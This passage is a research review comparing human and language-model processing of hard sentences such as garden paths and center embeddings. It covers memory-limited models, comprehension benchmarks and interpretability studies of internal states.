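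No restriction fitted reading times significantly better than the unmodified transformer, and the short windows fitted significantly worse in all six combinations of model size and training text. A content-based mechanism ranked first in five of the six. ALiBi scored below the unmodified transformer in all the two-layer models, including those trained on 2 billion tokens from the collection that Clark and colleagues used for their own two-layer model. ALiBi's advantage therefore seems to depend on details of training or analysis that are unrelated to human memory.

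The difference between the models helps explain why short windows failed after their earlier success. Among Bu and colleagues' small models, those that predicted text better still matched people better (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.92), so a restriction that worsens such a model's predictions should also worsen its match to people. Deleting context helped GPT-2 XL because that model was already past the point where better prediction stops improving the match.

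### Making retrieval harder

Limiting how many words a model can look up at once is closer to Lewis and Vasishth's theory, in which similar nouns compete for retrieval. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so it can retrieve many earlier words in parallel. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023), by William Timkey and Tal Linzen, describes a recurrent network with only one attention head. To predict what follows a verb, the network must learn features that help it find the right earlier word, such as whether a noun is a subject. Another noun with similar features can then interfere. The network's surprisal and attention both reflected this interference, in grammatical agreement and in meaning. Ordinary transformers make far fewer human-like agreement errors, such as accepting "The keys on the table is rusty".

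In *Memory efficiency and resource-rational encoding in sentence processing*, Xu, Dillon and Futrell (2026) limited how precisely a transformer stores the context, rather than how it retrieves it. They added adjustable random noise to the model's internal representations and trained it to predict words while limiting their total precision. The limit improved the fit to human reading times. It also made the stored representations more compressed and categorical, so some human-like forgetting may come from how people store words, before they retrieve them.

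For center embeddings, the clearest success is still Hahn and colleagues' model from the previous section, which tends to forget words that are easy to guess. But the five-token models in Nusbaumer and colleagues' study did worse than the neural models at the main verb. A memory limit can therefore help with nested sentences, but it matters which words the model forgets.

### Keeping fewer structures available

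A reader can remember every word of a garden-path sentence and still have stopped considering the correct analysis. If models give the correct analysis too much probability because they can keep many analyses at once, limiting them to fewer should make the critical word more surprising.

Timkey and Linzen tested this in *LM surprisal underpredicts garden path effects even with limited syntactic parallelism*, using networks that predict words and build explicit syntax trees at the same time. At each word, the program kept only the most probable partial trees, from 1 to 1,000 of them, and used those to calculate the next word's probability.

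Garden-path effects measured in bits were generally larger when the networks kept fewer trees, as expected. The effects were largest with one to five trees, but the fit to reading times on filler sentences was best with about 50. When converted to milliseconds, the predicted slowdowns were far too small at every setting.

Timkey and Linzen then removed every tree compatible with the correct reading, which forced the networks to stay with the wrong one. Even this did not produce large enough effects. The two-structure example from earlier sections, where the critical word had a surprisal of about 10 bits, shows how that can happen. If the network drops the correct structure and the wrong one does not allow the word, surprisal should be infinite. But if the network still gives the word a probability of 1 in 4,000, surprisal is about 12 bits, only 2 bits more than before.

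In this case the networks' grammar is too loose, not too good. They leave some probability for words that the structure they have built rules out. A stricter grammar alone would not produce human behavior, because a reader with only the wrong structure would find the critical word impossible and would need some way to recover. Surprisal theory doesn't provide one, so Timkey and Linzen suggest combining a limit on structures with an explicit process of reanalysis.

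### Whether models are only too good

The eye-tracking study by Timkey and colleagues allows the broadest test on hard sentences. It included eight sizes of Pythia at 19 points in training, ten tree-building networks that kept between 1 and 1,000 analyses, and two models that forget words as Hahn and colleagues' model does. Larger models and models with more training predicted smaller garden-path effects, as one would expect from Oh and Linzen's argument.

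However, the weaker models were still far from matching people. Limiting their memory or having them consider fewer analyses did not close the gap in rereading. If excess ability were the only problem, a model between very weak and very strong should match people, but none of the 409 sets of surprisal values did.

GPT-2's good match in forward reading is also hard to reconcile with the claim, because it suggests that the model's predictions at the critical word are not far too accurate.

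The claim that models are too good is therefore fairly convincing for large models on ordinary text, because they have learned rare words and names that many readers don't know, but weakening a model doesn't reliably bring it closer to people. For center embeddings, selective forgetting explains some human behavior that perfect memory does not. For garden paths, the claim correctly predicts the direction of the gap between models and people but explains little of its size. The claim could still be true if the restrictions tried so far are the wrong ones, since only two of the models in the eye-tracking study forget words in a way designed to resemble human forgetting.

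A decisive experiment would match models to people's knowledge and memory before comparing reading times. One group of people would read new garden-path and center-embedded sentences up to the critical word. Some would then write a continuation, to show which structure they expected, and others would answer a question about the earlier words, to show what they remembered. Researchers would train models with different amounts of text, memory limits and numbers of structures, then choose the model whose continuations and memory errors were closest to the first group's. A second group would read the full sentences while a camera tracked their eyes, and researchers would get the conversion rates from the filler sentences as usual.

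If the only problem with models is that they are too good, the matched model should predict both the small delays in forward reading and the long rereading, while stronger models should fail. If the matched model still predicts about 30 ms of extra rereading where people need 300 ms or more, its expectations and memory can't explain the gap, and the model needs something like reanalysis. Oh and Linzen propose related human experiments for ordinary text, such as asking readers which facts they already knew, or having them read stories that require them to remember a short list. These experiments would help set a model's knowledge and memory to human levels, but only a test on hard sentences can show whether that is enough to explain why people go back and reread.

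## Whether models misunderstand the sentences that people misunderstand

Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, found that many readers of garden-path sentences understand the end of the sentence correctly but keep part of their first misreading. Researchers had previously assumed that readers either repaired the sentence completely or failed to make sense of it.

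The standard example is the NP/Z garden path "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". It means that the man hunted something unnamed and the deer ran away. In one experiment, 36 students read such sentences at their own pace and then answered a question such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The table shows how often they wrongly said yes.

| Sentence | Short version | With "that was brown and graceful" after "deer" |
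| --- | --- | --- |
| While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 29% | 44% |
| While Bill hunted the deer paced in the zoo. | 11% | 31% |
| While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods. (control) | 11% | 16% |

Readers made more errors with the longer phrase, which gave them more time to settle into the wrong reading, and fewer when the ending made the misreading unlikely. They were about as confident in their wrong answers about likely misreadings as in their right answers, so they probably weren't guessing.

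Another 24 students answered questions about both halves of sentences like "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor". After garden-path sentences, they correctly said 88% of the time that the steak fell, but they also said 62% of the time that Harry chewed it. These figures add up to 150%, so many readers must have believed both.

Readers can also answer "yes" without misreading the sentence. If a man is hunting and the sentence mentions a deer, it is reasonable to guess that he is hunting the deer. When Christianson and colleagues reversed the clauses ("The steak fell to the floor as Harry chewed"), which removes the garden path, students still answered "yes" 49% of the time.

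To rule out such guesses, the study used verbs like "dressed". With no object, "Anna dressed" means she dressed herself, so nobody should infer that she dressed a baby. Sixteen students read sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", but with a longer description of the baby. They said Anna dressed the baby 66% of the time, but only 13% of the time when the clauses were reversed. This is the study's best evidence that the misreading itself persists.

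In *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) used eye tracking to investigate why readers can hold on to a mistaken first interpretation. Readers might never build the correct structure, or they might build it without discarding the first one. Slattery and colleagues favor the second explanation.

The abandoned reading also affects what people say next. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roger van Gompel and colleagues asked people to complete fragments such as "While the nurse washed". People gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time after reading a garden-path sentence and 29.1% of the time after reading the same sentence with a comma.

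### The same questions for language models

In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (February 2025) asked people and models questions like these. Ten people answered each question, and each person saw only one test sentence. People were right 95% of the time on simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37% on questions about the possible misreading.

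The table shows how often models correctly answered "no" to the misreading or, for most models, the average probability they gave to that answer. The first row shows results from Christianson and colleagues' 16 students for comparison, though the sentences only partly overlap. For the models, the last two columns include verbs like "rolled", which also make sense without an object.

| | "Hunted" type, garden path | "Hunted" type, clauses reversed | "Dressed" type, garden path | "Dressed" type, clauses reversed |
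| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students (2001) | 25% | 51% | 34% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 16% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 23% | 33% | 51% | 87% |
| o1-preview | 68% | 44% | 92% | 99% |

With verbs like "dressed", GPT-4 made much the same errors as the students. It did well when the clauses were reversed, so it could understand the words and the question, but it usually misread the garden-path sentences. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, rarely misread them.

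The scores for verbs like "hunted" are harder to interpret. O1-preview did better on the garden path than on the control, which shouldn't happen if the score measures only misreading. It probably inferred that the man was hunting the deer, as a person might. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "Not necessarily", but they follow earlier studies in scoring "no" as correct.

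Amouyal and colleagues also used a task that leaves less room for inference. Models had to split each sentence in two, for example into "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all models split over 90% of the sentences correctly when the clauses were reversed, so they evidently parsed "hunted" as having no object there, even when they answered that the man hunted the deer. Every model did worse on the garden-path sentences. The researchers also asked DALL-E 3, an image generator, to illustrate "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly". It drew the boy washing the dog, but illustrated the reversed sentence correctly.

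In October 2026, Ding used a better control that differed only by a comma after "hunted". Both versions mention the man, the hunting and the deer in the same order, so the inference that the man hunted the deer is about equally tempting in each. Open models answered yes much more often without the comma, and the effect was larger when the ambiguous phrase was longer, as it had been for the students.

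In models, too, the abandoned reading affects later text (see the next section). But Ding found that the sentences that most often led models to wrong answers were not the ones that most affected their later text. Among the ten models that answered simple control questions correctly, the correlation between wrong answers and the effect on later text ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. A wrong answer therefore doesn't reliably show how strongly the first reading persists inside a model.

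### Seven constructions and 31 models

In an October 2025 study, Amouyal and colleagues extended the comparison to seven constructions. They collected 5,380 human answers, ten for each sentence, and tested 31 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for GPT-5. Users can't turn off reasoning in OpenAI's reasoning models, so the GPT-5 scores are for low reasoning effort. The last column shows how many points GPT-5 gained on the hard sentences at high effort.

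| Construction | Example | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5, control sentences | Gain from more reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NP/Z | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13% | 32% | 27% | +55 |
| NP/VP | The complex houses married soldiers. | 19% | 45% | 80% | +36 |
| Depth charge | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28% | 83% | 94% | −1 |
| NP/S | The policeman saw the lights were off. | 30% | 45% | 53% | +47 |
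| Double center embedding | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32% | 98% | 95% | 0 |
| Single center embedding | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 37% | 100% | 100% | −1 |
| MV/RR | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 42% | 65% | 98% | +29 |

NP/VP is a fourth type of garden path. In a sentence about a housing complex that provides homes for married soldiers, "The complex houses" looks like a noun phrase, but "houses" is the verb.

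With little reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the four garden-path types and 93.7% on the other three constructions. People scored similarly low on both groups, averaging 25.8% and 32.4%. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the other constructions mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while garden paths require the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. This fits the distinction between the memory and reanalysis views.

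With more reasoning, GPT-5 reached 88.9% overall, and nearly all of the gain came from garden paths. Reasoning may let a model do something like reread the sentence knowing how it ends. But it didn't help every model. With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 27 points on NP/Z sentences, and the smallest Qwen and DeepSeek models did worse on all four garden-path types.

### Doubtful answer keys

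GPT-5's scores on the control sentences weaken the case that garden paths are especially hard for models. It averaged about 65% on the garden-path controls, which contain no garden path, and 96% on the other controls. This difference accounts for about 32 of the 47 points between its average on the garden-path sentences and its average on the other hard sentences. Something other than misparsing must be lowering its scores, most likely the answer key.

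After "The policeman saw the lights were off", Amouyal and colleagues asked whether the policeman saw the lights. They counted "no" as correct because he saw that they were off, but someone who sees that the lights are off has normally looked at them. GPT-5 got only 53% on these questions even when the sentence included "that", which removes the ambiguity. Other NP/S items are clearer. For example, a president who "declared war was not an option" did not declare war.

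The human scores on NP/S sentences look suspicious for the same reason. NP/S sentences slowed Huang and colleagues' readers least and MV/RR sentences slowed them most, yet people answered the NP/S questions correctly less often than the MV/RR questions. Many people may have understood the policeman sentence but disagreed with the answer key.

The clearest evidence comes from constructions whose control sentences have high scores. On MV/RR sentences, GPT-5 scored 98% on the controls but only 65% on the garden paths, so it did misread some of the garden paths at low reasoning effort. The NP/Z result is much weaker evidence, because GPT-5 scored slightly lower on the control than on the garden path. People also scored only 19% on the NP/Z controls, compared with 13% on the garden paths.

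The best-known depth-charge sentence, which Peter Wason and Shuli Reich described in 1979, is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." Almost everyone takes it to mean that we should ignore no head injury, however trivial. It means that we should ignore all head injuries, however trivial, just as "No missile is too small to be banned" means that we should ban all missiles, however small. Fewer than 10% of Wason and Reich's participants paraphrased the head-injury sentence correctly.

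One explanation is that all the negatives overload readers, who fall back on common sense. Another is that readers assume the writer made a slip and silently correct it. Some linguists argue that the pattern has become an idiom that means what people take it to mean. Amouyal and colleagues asked whether you can ignore head injuries and scored "yes" as correct. That answer key is wrong if the sentence is an idiom, and if readers are correcting a slip, "no" may be a sensible answer, given what the writer probably meant.

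Some models answered depth-charge sentences the way people do. GPT-4o got 32% of them right, compared with 78% of controls like "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored". GPT-4.1 got 63% and 99%. These gaps suggest that the models, like people, were correcting the sentences to something sensible, so garden paths aren't the only sentences that mislead strong models.

A model's bias toward "yes" or "no" can also affect its score. In the published examples, the correct answer is "no" for the garden paths and "yes" for depth-charge sentences. The smallest Llama model got between 29% and 35% on every kind of garden path and its control, but 80% on depth-charge sentences, far better than GPT-4o. A model that answered "yes" about 70% of the time, whatever the sentence, would get similar scores, so the Llama model probably didn't understand the negatives better than GPT-4o. Comparing a hard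 sentence with its control largely removes this bias, because the correct answer is usually the same for both.

### The human order of difficulty

To compare which constructions people and models find hardest, Amouyal and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. For $n$ constructions without ties, where $d$ is the difference between a construction's two ranks,

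$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The model closest to people was o4-mini. Its order of difficulty differed from theirs only by swapping two pairs of neighboring constructions, depth charge with NP/S and single center embedding with MV/RR. Four constructions were each one rank off, so the rank correlation was 1 − (6 × 4)/336, or 0.93. The same calculation gives about 0.69 for GPT-5 at low effort, mainly because MV/RR, the easiest construction for people, was only fourth easiest for GPT-5.

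A correlation based on seven items is easy to overinterpret. About one in forty random orderings would reach a correlation of 0.79 or higher, and Amouyal and colleagues tested many models. The human ranking is also uncertain. People scored 28.0% on depth charge sentences, 29.7% on NP/S and 32.3% on double center embedding, based on 400 answers for each type. The sampling error on each score is at least two points, so repeating the experiment could easily change their order.

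The general trend is more convincing than any single correlation. In the open model families, larger models' rankings of the constructions were usually closer to people's. The February study found a similar trend across hundreds of individual sentence-question pairs, where a few chance matches in rank matter much less.

But a model's scores can rank constructions in the same order as people's scores and still be much higher. So Amouyal and colleagues also checked whether each model did worse on the hard sentences than on their controls, as people do. Models of middling ability did so most consistently. On single center embeddings, for example, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 52% on the hard sentences and 51% on the controls, the 8-billion-parameter one scored 77% and 87%, and GPT-5 scored 100% on both.

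The test partly produces this pattern, because a model that guesses or gets everything right can't show a difficulty. Measuring how long models reason, or asking harder questions, might reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy here. Amouyal and colleagues also counted any difference in the same direction as humans' as a match, however small, so the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model matched on single center embeddings with 27% against 28%.

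Their rule works worst for NP/Z sentences. It classes GPT-5 as too strong to show the human pattern, but GPT-5 scored only 32% on the garden paths and 27% on the controls. A better explanation is that the answer key marks a reasonable inference as wrong.

### Nesting with less help from meaning

The questions in the October study covered only the innermost clause of each double center embedding. In "the teacher that the student liked", the words needed to answer "Who did the student like?" are next to each other. By the memory theory's count, the hardest verb is "called", which is outside this clause. GPT-5's 98% score therefore doesn't show that it understood the whole sentence.

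Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models about every noun in each sentence. Their test, CenterBench, has 9,720 questions on 360 sentences with one to six levels of embedding. Half of the sentences describe plausible events, such as a truck hitting a car. The other half swap verbs between nouns, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". A reader who relies on grammar should do equally well on both halves, while one who relies on knowing that horses neigh should do worse on the second.

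In October 2025, Madhusudan and colleagues reported results for DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without reasoning, the models got about 80% right at level one and 24 to 52% at level six. Plausibility made little difference at levels one and two. From level three, the models did better on plausible sentences, and the average gap exceeded nine points at level six.

The gap depends heavily on the question. The table shows Claude's percentage of correct answers for plausible and then implausible sentences.

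| Questions | Level 1 | Level 6 | Level 6 with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, such as who startled the dog | 99 / 95 | 81 / 43 | 95 / 92 |
| Medium, such as how many people or things the sentence mentions | 96 / 95 | 56 / 57 | 84 / 71 |
| Hard, such as what events led to the dog's action | 45 / 51 | 18 / 16 | 59 / 61 |

Without reasoning, nearly all of Claude's gap at level six came from the easy questions, where knowing what dogs or doctors usually do can supply the answer and the swapped verbs can suggest a wrong one. With reasoning, that gap fell from 38 points to 3, so Claude could then mostly work out these links. Madhusudan and colleagues also report a median gap of 26.8 points across Claude's combinations of level and question type. But the gap averaged over the medium or hard questions is close to zero at most levels, so large gaps in opposite directions must be canceling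 out.

The implausible sentences also differ in wording, with rare verbs and awkward sequences such as "trumpeted at echolocated roared" that could confuse a model regardless of plausibility. Madhusudan and colleagues argue that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible, so they treat the difference in wording as part of the test. That is reasonable for measuring whether models depend on familiar combinations, but it means the gap between plausible and implausible sentences can't be attributed to meaning alone.

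Some of the hard questions also have doubtful answer keys. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the key gives "none" as the consequence of the dog's involvement. A model that mentions the barking would lose the point, so low scores on these questions may reveal little about how well models understand grammar.

The comparison with people is much weaker. Madhusudan and colleagues describe people's scores as varying unpredictably, unlike the models' steady decline. On plausible sentences, people got 83% at level one, 67% at level two, 39% at level three and 72% at level four. But only 24 volunteers took part, and each percentage is based on 18 answers, from three people who each answered six questions about one sentence. The rise from 39% to 72% is a difference of six answers between two groups who read different sentences. This is far too little data to show that people and models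 process nested sentences differently.

### Time, practice and worked examples

People's scores depend on the procedure as much as models' scores do. In Christianson and colleagues' 2001 experiments, students read short NP/Z garden paths that were likely to be misread. They correctly rejected the misreading 71% of the time when they read at their own pace, and 56% of the time when each word appeared briefly. In Amouyal and colleagues' 2025 study, which used many of the same sentences, people correctly rejected it only 13% of the time. GPT-5's score of 32% is higher than people's score in the 2025 study but much lower than their scores in the 2001 experiments.

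The five-second limit may explain part of the difference. In the 2001 experiment with timed words, students' correct answers after these sentences took an average of 3.6 seconds, and some took much longer, so a five-second limit would stop some readers before they had worked out the right answer. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because people in the February 2025 study got 95% on simple questions with the same limit.

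The students also had more practice. They read ten practice sentences, including one of each experimental type, and then 134 sentences in the experiment. People in the 2025 studies had two practice items and then one test sentence. People who see only one test sentence can't learn the pattern, but they may also be less prepared to read carefully.

Models read under very different conditions from people, with the whole sentence still available while they answer. Amouyal and colleagues meant to keep the hard constructions out of the worked examples, but one example, "The doctor that the nurse called checked on the patient yesterday", has the same form as the banker and barber sentence. GPT-5 would probably have answered questions about such sentences correctly without that example, but smaller models may have benefited from it.

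An earlier dispute over nested sentences also concerned practice. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether transformers gave higher probabilities to the correct verb forms in such sentences. Dąbkowski and Beguš (2023) report in *Large Language Models and (Non-)Linguistic Recursion* that the models scored below chance on long-range links, and that Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers process grammar much less robustly than people. Andrew Lampinen replied that the people had received instructions and training but the models had not. When he gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had.

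Daniel Hardt's 2025 results support the same conclusion. Amouyal and colleagues report that models in his study answered questions about center-embedded sentences almost perfectly after seeing examples. According to Madhusudan and colleagues, GPT-4 stayed accurate up to three or four levels of embedding, although Hardt did not control for plausibility.

Examples may help models only by explaining the task, in which case the models could understand nested sentences all along. Or they may teach a shortcut, such as matching the last noun with the first verb and working outward. Practice may help people in either way too. Lampinen's criticism of the original comparison is convincing, but success after examples only shows what a model can learn to do with a construction, and the model may handle the same construction differently in ordinary text without examples.

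Dąbkowski and Beguš asked GPT-4 to add layers to a sentence that already contained nested clauses, and it produced a triple center embedding. But they didn't test people, and adding a clause on request is a different task from understanding a nested sentence on first reading.

Researchers also disagree about whether to ask models for judgments or measure the probabilities they assign to sentences. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and concluded that the models' judgments were unreliable. In 2024, Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied that the probabilities models assigned to matched sentences agreed well with human judgments. This result fits Hu and Levy's earlier finding that direct questions can underestimate a model's grammatical ability.

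However, a model that agrees with people about center embeddings is rejecting grammatical sentences. Amouyal and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues' study as showing that models, like people, rate such sentences as ungrammatical. Probabilities are a better measure of what a model predicts, but they don't show whether it understood who did what.

Some comparisons are too small to support a conclusion. Shormani (2024), in *Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT*, gave one double center embedding to ChatGPT-3.5 and to 15 people, who had 24 hours to answer, and concluded that the human brain is still far ahead. One sentence could not show how well ChatGPT handles the construction, even if it had answered perfectly.

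Giving models the same task as people can also be misleading. When Ding repeated van Gompel and colleagues' sentence-completion experiment with 12 models, seven showed the opposite of the human effect. They gave the next verb an object less often after a garden path than after the version with a comma. But up to 29% of the models' completions were garden paths without commas, apparently in imitation of the sentence they had just read. People had completed the fragments aloud, so they had no punctuation to imitate. When Ding removed those completions, all 12 models showed the human effect.

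Ding's October 2026 study is the newest of these tests, but it covers only open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The commercial models in the other studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones. GPT-5 already answered most garden-path questions correctly when it reasoned at length, so newer models that also reason at length should rarely be misled. It is less clear whether they would still misread garden paths when they have to answer immediately, which is the condition most like the one people read under in Amouyal and colleagues' study.

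## What happens inside a model when it meets a hard sentence

When a model answers that the man hunted the deer, it may never have found the correct structure, or it may have found it and still answered from the first reading. Researchers can't tell which happened from the model's answers or its surprisal, but they can inspect and change its internal states, which they can't do with a human reader. They have used these methods to study whether a model represents one reading or several before the critical word, and whether it revises anything afterwards.

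### Probes, sparse features and interventions

A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, called the word's internal state. Every layer updates this list using the states of the earlier words. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the list has 512 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. For example, Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, cite a neuron that responds to sentences about song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates.

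A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. Researchers record the states for sentences whose structure they know, then train the probe to predict, for example, whether one word is the object of another. If the probe succeeds, the states contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Sparse features come from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a state $x$ as a much longer list $f$ and then reconstructs the state from it:

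$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and penalizes entries of $f$ that aren't zero, so only a few of the 32,768 entries are active at any word. Each entry is a feature that corresponds to one direction in the original list of numbers. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

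An intervention changes a state inside the model and lets the model finish its calculation. If switching a feature off changes the output, the model was using that feature. Testing every feature this way would take too long, so Hanna and Mueller estimate each feature's effect by multiplying its activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. For example, an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.05 give an estimated effect of 0.1. Because the slope can vary between zero and the feature's actual activation, they average it over several levels in that range.

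### Two readings before the critical word

Hanna and Mueller gave Pythia NP/Z fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma fits next if the politician signed the bill, and "was" fits if the bill is the subject of a new clause. For NP/S fragments such as "The guitarist knew the song", they compared a full stop with "was". Pythia favored the misleading reading in NP/Z fragments and the correct one in NP/S fragments. This matches the human order of difficulty. They left MV/RR out of the later analyses because both chosen continuations were improbable.

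They found 65 features in Pythia with a large estimated effect on this choice for NP/Z sentences and 155 for NP/S sentences, and labeled them by hand. Most were word detectors in the first layers. One responds only to "the", and it affects which reading the model favors even though "the" is compatible with both. Grammatical features were more common in the later layers. One is active wherever a subordinate clause could end, another on the subjects of embedded clauses, and a third on objects and on nouns in prepositional phrases. A few features had no clear meaning.

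The interventions confirmed that the grammatical features affect Pythia's predictions. In NP/Z fragments, Hanna and Mueller switched off the object features at "bill", switched on the subject features there, and moved the end of the clause from "bill" to "signed". Pythia then favored "was". The reverse change in NP/S fragments made it favor the full stop. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The interventions also worked on nearly 16,000 sentences from Huang and colleagues' benchmark, although Hanna and Mueller had found the features using only a few dozen sentences.

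The results were less clear for Gemma 2, a larger model with about 2 billion parameters. In NP/S fragments, the intervention raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered the probability of "was" to almost zero. The full stop became more likely than "was", but other tokens had over 99% of the probability, so the intervention may have disrupted the model more than it changed its reading of the fragments.

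Pythia activated, on average, more than half of the features for each reading of the ambiguous fragments. If each fragment activated features for only one reading, the two averages could not add up to more than 100%, so some fragments must have activated features for both. Probes also gave both structures some probability, but this evidence is weaker because they usually did the same for fragments that allow only one reading.

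The selected features explain only part of the model's behavior. Hanna and Mueller kept these features, switched off the rest, and measured how much of the model's preference remained. A score of 1 means the selected features reproduce the full preference. Pythia scored 0.20 on NP/S and 3.48 on NP/Z. The NP/Z selection evidently left out many features that favor the misleading reading. Scores came close to 1 only when the selection included many hundreds of features.

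Still, the interventions are good evidence that a model can use grammatical information to favor one reading without discarding the other, as surprisal theory assumes readers do. They don't show what the model does after it reads the critical word, because these features predict that word before the model reads it.

### Earlier words stay as they were

In a left-to-right transformer, the state of word $i$ at layer $\ell$ depends only on that word and the ones before it:

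$$h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

The model's state for a word doesn't depend on later words. When the model reaches "ran" in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", its states for "hunted" and "the deer" don't change. Any correction has to happen in the states for "ran" and the words after it, which can use the earlier states differently.

This restriction changes how to interpret the probe used in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models 24 NP/Z sentences one chunk at a time and used the probe to recover a syntax tree after each chunk. The probe computes a distance between each pair of word states, then links the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. For example, "hunted" and "deer" might be 2 units apart and linked before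 "ran" appears. If "ran" is then 1 unit from "deer" and 1.5 from "hunted", the smallest tree links both words to "ran" and drops the link between them. The tree changes even though GPT-2's states for "hunted" and "deer" do not.

The table shows how many of the 24 sentences shifted to the correct structure.

| Model | No comma, after critical word | No comma, end of sentence | Comma, after critical word | Comma, end of sentence |
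| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 7 | 11 | 12 | 15 |

Li and colleagues compare these results with data from Christianson and colleagues, in which people answered comprehension questions correctly 35% of the time when the sentence had no comma and 73% when it had one. RoBERTa's figures by the end of the sentence, 46% and 63%, look similar, but only the human figures measure answers to questions. When RoBERTa was given the same questions, its answers matched people's poorly. A model evidently doesn't have to base its answers on the tree that a probe finds in it.

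Li and colleagues also looked for attention heads that linked "deer" more strongly to "ran" than to "hunted", and found some among the 1,600 heads in LLaMA-2. This analysis was exploratory, and the two weights aren't strictly comparable in a left-to-right model, because one measures attention from "ran" back to "deer" and the other measures attention from "deer" back to "hunted". The researchers didn't switch any heads off, so the weights don't show whether the model needs those heads to understand the sentence.

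Ding found that an abandoned reading affects what a model writes next. The unchanged states may help explain this, since at every later word the model can still use a state it computed when "the deer" looked like the verb's object.

### Answering questions without the grammatical features

Hanna and Mueller also tested whether models reuse grammatical features when they answer questions. They define repair as relying, at or after the critical word, on features for a particular reading that the model had already computed. Reanalysis, in their sense, means ignoring those features and working only from neutral information such as the words and their parts of speech, possibly to compute new grammatical features. (These are narrower definitions than those in the human literature, where repair is often a kind of reanalysis.)

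Pythia gave the same answer to every question, so Hanna and Mueller studied Gemma 2, which got 83% right for NP/S sentences and 71% for NP/Z. They compared the features that mattered for its answers with those that mattered for predicting the critical word. The overlap was 0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z, and switching the word-prediction features on or off barely changed its accuracy on the questions. The most influential features in the question task had little to do with grammar. Many made "yes" or "no" more likely, such as one active on phrases like "Of course". They conclude that the model neither repaired its earlier analysis nor built a new one.

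That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The features selected for predicting the critical word reproduced only 7% of Gemma's preference on NP/S and 23% on NP/Z, so the comparison leaves out most of the mechanism. The scoring may also understate the effect of grammatical features. Each sentence had one question whose answer was "yes" and one whose answer was "no". A feature that marks the deer as the subject should push the model toward "yes" on one and "no" on the other. If the scores were averaged over both questions, these effects would cancel out, while a feature that always favors "yes" would keep its full score. A safer conclusion is that a model can answer most of these questions correctly without relying much on the particular features it used to predict the critical word.

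### Models that see the whole sentence

Bidirectional models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words, and each word's state can depend on words to its right. When such a model receives the text with "ran" added, it recalculates its states for "hunted" and "the deer" from scratch, carrying nothing over from the shorter text. RoBERTa's changing trees in Li and colleagues' study therefore show how its analysis differs from one prefix to the next. A model that receives the whole sentence at once may never have adopted the wrong reading.

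Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, compared causal and bidirectional models on 100 garden-path sentences and their controls. For the bidirectional models, they hid one word at a time and measured how improbable it was given all the others. On NP/Z sentences, the critical word's score was on average 6.18 higher than in the control for two GPT-2 models, and 2.51 higher for three bidirectional models. Baitalik and Datta stress that the two scores measure different quantities. A verb like "ran" is easy to guess when "into the woods" is visible, so the smaller effect in bidirectional models may come only from their access to later words.

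They also compared each model's states for the critical word in the garden-path sentence and in the control. Excluding the token-lookup layer, the states differed most at about the first layer in the bidirectional models, layer 5 of 12 in GPT-2 and layer 17 of 24 in GPT-2 medium. The models may or may not be revising anything at those layers. Only two left-to-right models passed the checks for faulty output, so the contrast between left-to-right and bidirectional models needs to be tested on more models.

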